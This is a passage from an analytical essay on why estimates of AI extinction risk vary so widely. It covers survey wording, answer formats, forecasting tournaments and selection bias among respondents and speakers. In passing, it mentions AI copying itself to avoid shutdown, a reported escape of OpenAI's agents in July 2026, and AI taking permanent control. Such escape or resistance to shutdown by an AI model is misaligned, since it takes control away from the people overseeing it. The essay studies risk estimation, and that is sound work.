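Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the sceptics and the concerned participants had misunderstood each other or made too little effort. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

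Participants might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would soon settle the argument. They therefore looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. This average depends on how likely each answer is as well as how much it would change people's views, so a crux can score poorly even if an unlikely answer would change many minds.

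The two groups also tended to find different evidence persuasive. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human intentions would go, while sceptics were more interested in whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to gain power. A useful follow-up would ask the same 22 people whether the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 changed their forecasts.

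Much of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought the rapid extinction of a widespread species was unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. More facts about current AI systems won't easily resolve a dispute over which history is the right comparison.

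Some of the gap may depend on how existential catastrophe was defined. An outcome short of extinction counted only if the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for a million years. One critic from the concerned side thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes expected from AI, because AI could take control permanently while the economy kept growing. The researchers replied that a very large gap remained when they tried an alternative definition.

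The study shows that intelligent, well-informed people can understand each other's case and still give risk estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed so strongly, so it can't show how most experts would respond to weeks of argument.

### A lower bar for "catastrophic"

Experts gave much higher probabilities in a study from MIT and the University of Queensland. The 272 participants came from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries (MIT Sloan, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study had three rounds in late 2025.

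In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, even with mitigations in place. They put five of the risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. According to IDM, many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

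Over nearly the same period, LEAP experts put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3%. The Delphi experts' estimate for each of those five risks is more than thirty times LEAP's estimate for all AI risks together. Differences between the two groups of experts could explain some of this gap, but the Delphi study's looser sense of "catastrophic" probably explains most of it. For example, people could reasonably call mass unemployment catastrophic even if no one died from it.

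The smaller disaster in LEAP is a much closer match to the Delphi risks. Experts' answers imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, similar to the figures for the five highest Delphi risks. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest, although the Delphi list also includes gradual harms that LEAP's single-event question might not capture.

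The 24 probabilities also don't give a clear overall figure, because the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome depends on how far the risks overlap. If the risks were independent, with five at 10% and the rest at 5%, that chance would be 1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹, or about 78%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 10%. Some clearly do overlap, since an AI system with dangerous capabilities could also be used for cyberattacks.

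## Experiments on how the probability is asked for

Even when all groups answer a survey question about the same event and deadline, their answers can depend on how they have to express the probability. The largest known effect comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers asked the same members of the public the same extinction questions in two formats. The typical answers differed by a factor of more than half a million.

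### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The organisers recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and asked them for percentages. The median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures were between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%). Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the survey in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, where he recalls wondering whether the specialists had told them anything that random people on the internet couldn't have.

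The organisers then asked the same people again, this time first listing ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

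The original estimate for all causes was 5%, or 750,000 times the new estimate of 1 in 15 million. For AI, the original estimate was 2%, or 600,000 times the new estimate of 1 in 30 million. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of 160 million lives, compared with about 270 at 1 in 30 million.

The change in format also affects how the public compares with other groups. When asked for a percentage, the public gave an estimate for AI about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Its answer in the second format was more than 100,000 times lower than that same 0.38%. This comparison isn't fair, because the superforecasters never answered in the second format, but it shows how easily a difference in format could be mistaken for a difference in opinion.

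### Why the answers may have changed

The organisers changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. The smallest of these above zero, 1%, is 10,000 times as high as one in a million. Survey instructions may encourage this. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean. Someone who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely has to work out how many zeros to type after the decimal point. But at least some people were willing to enter very small decimals, since the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001% in the tournament's percentage survey, so whole numbers can't be the full explanation.

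People may also use "5%" as another way of saying "unlikely". Karger told 80,000 Hours that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election predictions, where 5% is low, and odds in lotteries, where one in a million is ordinary. So the same person could choose "5%" in one survey and "1 in 15 million" in another to express the same vague belief that extinction is unlikely.

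The third explanation is that people anchored on the rare events in the list. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger isn't sure whether these people were very bad at judging small probabilities or wanted to say that extinction was less likely than anything on the list. In either case, their answer depended on which events the researchers had listed, so "1 in 30 million" may be no closer to a considered belief than 2%.

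Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, well above the lightning figure. Karger gave the true figure as about 1 in 50,000. This was one person's guess, though, and there are no statistics on extinction from AI to check an estimate against.

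A better experiment would vary the format and the examples separately. Some people would answer in percentages and others in odds, and within each group some would see rare events and others common ones, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6). The likely cause of lower estimates would be anchoring if they appeared whenever people saw rare events, or the format if they appeared whenever people answered in odds. Earlier experiments on ordinary hazards suggest that format matters by itself. People's estimates differed strongly depending on whether they filled in "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and seeing comparison risks didn't reduce the difference.

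### Whether experts' estimates have the same problem

Critics argue that the experts' figures could be just as sensitive to the question format. When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2024, his team had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. He said the public's result should give pause to anyone who thinks that 0.3% or 3% is correct.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One critic agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% would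 become about 1 in 330,000, so the superforecasters would be slightly more worried than the experts. These factors are invented to illustrate that the gap between the two groups could partly reflect how each responds to percentages.

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defends its 5% median in the AI Impacts FAQ. She first argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for probabilities far below 1%. Replacing them with those smaller values wouldn't change the median, because the answers are already below 5%, and would lower the mean by less than one percentage point.

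The argument that people who mean a tiny number enter 0% or 1% is a good reply to the idea that researchers were rounding. It is weaker against the idea that they used 5% to mean "unlikely", since someone doing that isn't rounding a smaller number. It also doesn't fit the public's results, because the public's median for extinction from all causes was 5% before the second format reduced it to 1 in 15 million. Either members of the public are worse than researchers at expressing small probabilities, or the second format changed what they thought.

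Grace also argues that the criticism doesn't fit the full range of answers. Many researchers gave answers as high as 10% or 50%, and it is unclear what those answers would mean if 5% means less than 1%. It would be odd if many researchers truly believed the probability was above 10% but hardly any believed it was around 5%.

At least 41% of researchers gave a 10% chance or more on each version of the direct extinction question. Even if everyone who answered below 10% meant zero, the mean would be at least 0.41 × 10% = 4.1%. But the median on the basic version would fall to zero, because at least half of the answers were 5% or lower. This argument therefore supports the finding that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk more strongly than it supports the 5% median. It also assumes that people who answer 10% or 15% mean it literally, and Khan's answer gives some reason to doubt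 that.

Her third point is that the effect is extreme and surprising and that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen it only once. Karger's follow-up with a shorter list is a partial exception. Its answers again depended on the examples, but it came from the same team and also involved the public. Having one surprising result is a reason for caution about the exact factor of 600,000, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are immune, because nobody appears to have tested them.

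Grace adds that even if other teams found the same effect, the lower answers might not be more reliable. That is true, and the percentages might not be more reliable either. She also expects that people who think about extinction at length will come across other rare events and, if the effect is real, lower their estimates. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates, but coming across rare events over several years isn't the same as reading a list of them just before answering.

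The survey's own paper is more cautious than the FAQ. Grace and colleagues accept that the format could have influenced their respondents to some degree, but think the effect may have been smaller because the respondents knew the field and were used to numbers.

The tournament provides some further evidence. Answering in percentages, its AI experts gave extinction from AI a 0.02% chance by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2100, so they could evidently use small decimals and chose not to for the later date. With few exceptions, their individual answers for 2100 ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the public also gave a tiny figure for 2030 and a much larger one for 2100, and its 2100 figure still fell sharply when the format changed.

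Better evidence may come from forecasts that researchers can check. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events with low and moderate probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. In late 2025, a LEAP author said that the panel included tests of wording and format, and promised to share more about them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of experts' extinction estimates in percentages and in odds.

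Until someone does, ESPAI is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, but weak evidence that the typical researcher would defend an estimate of 5% over one of 0.5%.

### What changed when ESPAI changed its wording

Grace and colleagues did test other changes to their questions. They assigned the three versions of the direct extinction question at random, so any large difference between the answers should come from the wording:

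| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The version about losing control produced the highest figure, although it should have produced the lowest or tied for it with the basic version, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since random assignment would produce a gap this large between the first two means less than 1% of the time. The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians were again 5% and 10%. Naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have thought the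 question was about the chance of extinction if humans had already lost control.

Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two points, a difference small enough to be chance. Researchers may think that nearly all the danger falls within the next century. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline, as people often do when they have only a rough idea of the answer.

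AI Impacts concludes that the 5% figure is robust because all versions of the question gave similar medians. That is reasonable evidence that the figure doesn't depend much on how the event is worded. But every version asked for a percentage and none included a list of rare events, so the similar medians can't rule out the effect that Karger and his colleagues found in the public.

Wording made a much larger difference to forecasts of when AI will match humans. One group of researchers was asked about every task and gave a 50% chance by 2047. A separate group was asked about every occupation and gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. In the 2022 survey the gap was 104 years, from 2060 to 2164.

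Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for all occupations than for all tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although the question was about when machines would be able to do the work.

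The third test varied the form of the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely AI was to reach a milestone by each one. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the estimated 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities, although someone with a settled forecast should give matching answers in both formats.

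Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The headline date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups, which separately imply about 2040 and 2057. The format can't explain why forecasts became earlier between 2022 and 2023, because even the later 2023 forecast, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

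A format effect this large could create a false gap between groups. If one pollster asked researchers about fixed probabilities and another asked the public about fixed dates, researchers could appear to expect human-level AI 17 years sooner even if both groups had the same beliefs. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* avoids this problem by asking some respondents about fixed dates and others about fixed probabilities.

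### The LEAP scenarios

In late 2025, a dispute over LEAP showed that the people who report a survey's results can also misinterpret its questions. In the panel's first survey, participants read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at that time as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario, although the figure was a predicted share of panelists.

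Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. A second forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid". Both enter 26%, although the second gives rapid progress no chance.

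Election forecasts show the same difference. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes* reports that forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning, based on projections that she would get 56–60% of the electoral college vote.

The best answer to the LEAP question depends on how the organisers score it. As titotal explains, LEAP squares each error, which rewards the average prediction, or 26% for the first forecaster above. If LEAP had not squared the errors, her best answer would have been 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few participants would have worked this out during a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having estimated a probability instead.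 Others may have done the same, so nobody can convert the 23% back into a probability with any confidence.

Karger and the other LEAP researchers asked forecasters to predict the panel's votes because votes can be counted even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. The organisers can then score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Karger also argued that asking about the panel separates a forecaster's own stubbornness from his prediction of what his peers will say. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict the other panelists' votes accurately. In 2022 the tournament had used a similar method for distant events, paying people to predict what other groups would say because nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time.

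titotal accepted the case for questions that the organisers can score, but replied that a single number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from her view of the panel. He suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking a separate question about how the panel would vote. Karger also said that the problem had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the report. He still considered it important, because few of the other questions asked about AI progress as a whole.

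The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report by early December 2025. The institute now says in its announcement that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description but can't show which question each participant had in mind.

A separate objection was that the scenarios could have influenced the answers. Even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and participants had no option for less progress. One critic thought this made large advances look like the minimum. A LEAP author replied that the "best matching" wording also covers slower progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The two sides disagreed about what AI could already do as well as about the future, which makes it hard to write a neutral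 starting point.

In Karger and colleagues' study of AI's economic effects, a different group of AI experts stated their probabilities for three similar scenarios directly. On average, they gave rapid progress 16% and slow progress 38%. Their figure for rapid progress is lower than LEAP's, as expected if predicted votes exaggerate small probabilities. But confusion about how the panel would vote should pull all three answers towards a third, so it can't explain why LEAP's figure for slow progress was only 28%. Differences between the two groups of experts, or between the descriptions they read, probably account for some of the gap.

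The choice between the two sets of figures has little effect on LEAP's forecasts of a global catastrophe. With the predicted votes as weights, the risk after moderate progress has to be about 4% to match the experts' overall forecast for 2100. With the directly stated probabilities, it has to be about 6%. Both figures lie between the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

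## Who enters the field, who answers and who speaks

A survey of AI researchers includes only people who chose to work in AI, opened the invitation and decided to reply. This self-selection distorts the results when those choices depend on how dangerous people think AI is. It can also occur when people decide whether to attend an event or speak in public, and it can raise or lower estimates.

### Choosing a career

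Worry about AI draws people into safety work, and this self-selection should raise safety specialists' estimates. It probably explains part of the 25% median estimate at the 2026 summit on existential security.

Among people who build AI, the same process should push estimates down. Someone who thinks a technology could well kill everyone has a strong reason not to help develop it, so the people who remain will tend to think the danger is small or manageable. Kestin and Soares mention this possibility when they compare their Harvard audience with ESPAI's researchers. They add that researchers' sense of how hard the technical problems are could raise their estimates instead.

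Other career choices counteract this downward effect on estimates. People who think AI will never amount to much have little reason to enter the field. They would also give low estimates of extinction risk, so their absence raises the average. Some people who worry about AI's risks join the leading companies, hoping to make the technology safer. Selection towards low estimates is therefore plausible among people who build AI, but its size is unknown.

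Working in a field can also change what people believe about it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped create modern AI, describes this in an open letter to other researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. This is one person's memory of his own motives, and he now campaigns for the opposite view. But if his experience is common, surveys of people who build AI would produce low estimates even if worried people were just as likely as others to enter the field.

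### How much non-response it would take

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. A survey's estimates of AI risk will be too high if worried researchers are keener than others to answer questions about the future of AI, and too low if they are busier or more tired of the subject.

ESPAI's median of 5% could be higher than the median for all researchers if the more worried ones were more likely to respond. The median means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If only 30% of all researchers would give such an answer, they would have to respond at 2.33 times the rate of everyone else to make up half of the respondents. With ESPAI's overall response rate of 15%, that means 25% of the more worried researchers responding, compared with 10.7% of the rest. Respondents from each group would then make up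 7.5% of the people invited (0.3 × 25% and 0.7 × 10.7%).

In general, if the true share is q, the more worried group must answer at (1 − q)/q times the rate of the others:

| True share who would give 5% or more (q) | Required ratio of response rates | More worried researchers who answer | Other researchers who answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 2.33 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 37.5% | 9.4% |
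| 10% | 9 | 75% | 8.3% |

The required ratio is the same at any overall response rate, but a low response rate allows more extreme ratios. If 60% of researchers had answered, the worried half of respondents would be 30% of everyone invited, so the true share couldn't be below 30%. At a 15% response rate, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the missing researchers were worried, to 92.5%, if all of them were. We can therefore learn very little from the response rate alone, and the case for trusting ESPAI has to rest on evidence about who answered.

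The ratios in the table are also minimums, because they bring the share only up to half. On ESPAI's general question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the true share were 30%, the more worried researchers would have had to answer at 3.2 times the rate of the others to produce that result. If they had been twice as likely to answer, the true median would be below 5%, but about 41% of researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least that chance.

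Response rates do differ between groups by roughly this much. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered the 2023 survey and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. In the example with a true share of 30%, the less worried researchers respond at 71% of the average rate, which is a smaller shortfall than the survey had among women or people in industry.

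However, these differences probably had little effect on the median. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, and highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so if the missing people in Asia hold similar views, their absence lowered the result. The most important bias would arise if researchers' opinions about AI risk affected whether they responded, and this can't be checked from their web pages.

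### Why some researchers decline

At least one prominent researcher refused to take the survey because of its content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions, because he thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted funding for careful analysis of each risk instead, and doubted that most respondents were doing any.

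If many researchers reacted as he did, the survey lost people who would probably have given low estimates. But people can decline for other reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people, who have fewer emails to answer, and people who want to be heard. The lower response among highly cited researchers fits her guess about junior people. Some critics of the survey also took part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the questions and later regretted it because he thought they encouraged baseless speculation.

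Katja Grace replies to the charge of bias in the AI Impacts FAQ. Her first piece of evidence is that the invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and did not mention risk, so most people couldn't have used their views about extinction to decide whether to open the survey. Some could have guessed that it covered risk, because the emails included the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of affiliations and logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

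Grace also points out that about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. That is good evidence that few people quit in protest partway through, but it leaves out those who looked at the survey and left without answering anything. She puts them at about 15% of the people who saw any questions. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

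Even a pessimistic assumption about this group changes the result only modestly. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and people who never opened the survey resemble those who did, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. The real effect was probably much smaller, since people also abandon surveys because they are busy or bored.

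Grace accepts that safety researchers are more likely to take part, and a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the other respondents did too. The 5% median among researchers who had barely thought about the subject also suggests that concern is not limited to people with a strong interest in it.

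Together, these facts rule out the idea that committed worriers produced the 5% median. They are weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they find the subject silly or harmful, since removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add those objectors to it. The result for people with little prior interest partly addresses this problem, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to boycott a survey over it. But researchers who consider all speculation about the future a waste of time might ignore even a vague invitation, and they may well give lower estimates than their colleagues.

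In 2024 Grace's team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, but only twelve people used it. Two of them said they expected such research to encourage campaigns to slow AI progress and to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, and they wanted to prevent this. People with these objections probably give lower estimates of extinction risk than their colleagues, so their absence would raise the survey's result.

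She thinks opinion might explain around 10% of refusals at most. If all those people would have answered below 5% and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would again fall to about 53%. Twelve replies are far too few to establish the 10% figure, but the organisers could run a better study by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random, pursuing them by phone and paying them much more than $50. Grace mentions higher payments as a possible improvement, though they would have to be large, because an earlier trial of $100 didn't raise the response rate.

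### The lower response to the UCL survey

The UCL survey, which some critics prefer and in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, had an even lower response rate than ESPAI. Grace puts it at 4%, against 15% for ESPAI, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. Both UCL figures come from the same 99,516 invitations. 7,595 people started the survey (7.6%) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%), but the team analysed only the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box (4.3%).

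ESPAI's 15% response rate counts everyone who answered any question, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6%. ESPAI's rate was still higher, partly because its organisers paid people. In an early test, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and far more of the group offered money responded. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. Payment also affects bias, because it gives people with no special interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 30% of the people who started the UCL survey didn't finish it, compared with 5% for ESPAI.

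The UCL result may still be accurate, and if it isn't, the direction of the error is unclear. People who answer an unpaid survey from a department that studies science and society may care unusually strongly about AI's present effects, which would make concern about existential risk look rarer than it is. But if 10% of researchers would have named existential risk, they would have had to be less than a third as likely to answer as everyone else to produce the reported 3.4%. A bias that strong seems unlikely, so it is probably true that few researchers name existential risk first, although the exact figure may be wrong.

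### Attending an event

Attendance can distort estimates more than response rates do, because people usually know an event's subject before they decide to go. A lecture on extinction attracts people who already take it seriously, while a trade fair for AI products probably attracts people who expect AI to go well. Attendance can therefore push estimates up or down.

On 11 March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey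 before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 people present, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both responses for 89 people.

Before and after the event, people chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Most (61%) chose the same range both times, and 29 of the 35 who changed their answer raised it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares represent by their midpoints, so the reported rise from 50% to 70% overstates the typical change.

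Newcomers changed their minds most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, which could easily have happened by chance. The experts may have already heard all the arguments, or they may have found Kestin's counterarguments more persuasive than newcomers did. People at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates before the talk, so the experts had not simply started too high to go higher.

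The study has serious limits as evidence about persuasion. It had no comparison group, and people who had just spent an hour hearing about extinction may have felt some pressure to report more concern. Some of the 40 people who completed only the first survey may have left because the talk didn't convince them. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks later, so the effect may have faded. One of them was the speaker and had a clear interest in the result. Their paper discusses the self-selected audience, the social pressure and the limits of studying a single event with a single speaker.

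The study is more useful as evidence about who attends. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey with the same wording, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Two years of AI progress may explain some of this gap, and only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates. Still, the lecture's attendees can't be assumed to represent people at Harvard in general.

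### Joining a forecasting tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted for months and required far more of its participants than a lecture does. To find experts, the organisers contacted groups that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers chose those with the most relevant experience.

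This produced two groups with very different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. Some of the eightfold gap between their forecasts of extinction from AI may therefore reflect who took part rather than a general difference between specialists and generalists. The 42% figure includes experts on other risks, such as nuclear weapons and climate, so the share among the AI experts could have been higher or lower.

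Recruiting through such networks should raise the experts' estimates, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Correcting for a similar imbalance hardly changed the LEAP panel's main results, but those results were mostly about AI progress.

Dropping out is another form of selection. Roughly half of the experts left before the end of the tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. If experts who found the extinction questions far-fetched were quicker to leave, the experts' final median would be too high. But the experts may equally have left because they had demanding jobs, while the superforecasters already forecast as a hobby.

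Superforecasters are not a neutral sample either. They earned the title mainly on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often right. If people who tend to predict little change are also slow to accept that a new technology could transform the world, selecting forecasters for their accuracy on short-range questions could lower the group's estimates of extinction risk.

### Speaking in public

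The public mostly hears from people who choose to speak and whom journalists choose to quote. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that this process rewards alarm. He says warnings are an easy way to attract attention, and that a company can impress investors by suggesting that its technology is powerful enough to destroy the world. He also says large developers can use fear to push for rules that burden their competitors, especially those who release their models openly.

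Ng also describes how a person's public position might grow more extreme. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receives praise or attention, and makes a stronger one next time. After a few such steps, wanting to be consistent with past statements makes it harder to return to a milder view. If this is common, people's public estimates should be higher than those they would give in an anonymous survey.

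He gives no data for this observation and concedes that it is hard to guess why any particular person speaks out. He also says that he strongly supports open-source AI, which the regulations he criticises could restrict. Dismissing the danger can also win attention. An expert who calls extinction a fantasy may be invited to debates and praised by people who dislike regulation, and may feel the same pressure to stay consistent.

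Company employees may also put their jobs at risk by speaking publicly, which should make them sound calmer than they are. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher whose account Bengio quotes, described an atmosphere of near resignation at the company. He said people avoided drawing attention to themselves and tried to make their own work safe, even when they saw a decent chance of losing control of AI. If he is right, these employees' silence isn't evidence that they think the risk is low.

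Some employees do feel able to speak without leaving, though. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Their endorsement doesn't show how many others agreed, or whether people at companies with a different culture would feel as safe.

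Some people may be under pressure to sound alarmed about AI risk while others are under pressure to stay quiet. A campaigner or an executive may benefit from giving a dramatic figure, while an engineer at the same event benefits from saying nothing. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to the average view, which they could overstate or understate. Anonymous surveys remove much of this pressure, which is a strong reason to prefer them even when their response rates are low.

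### When worried staff leave

In his letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio asks researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also sees a need for these researchers at organisations like his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that such organisations lack time and staff.

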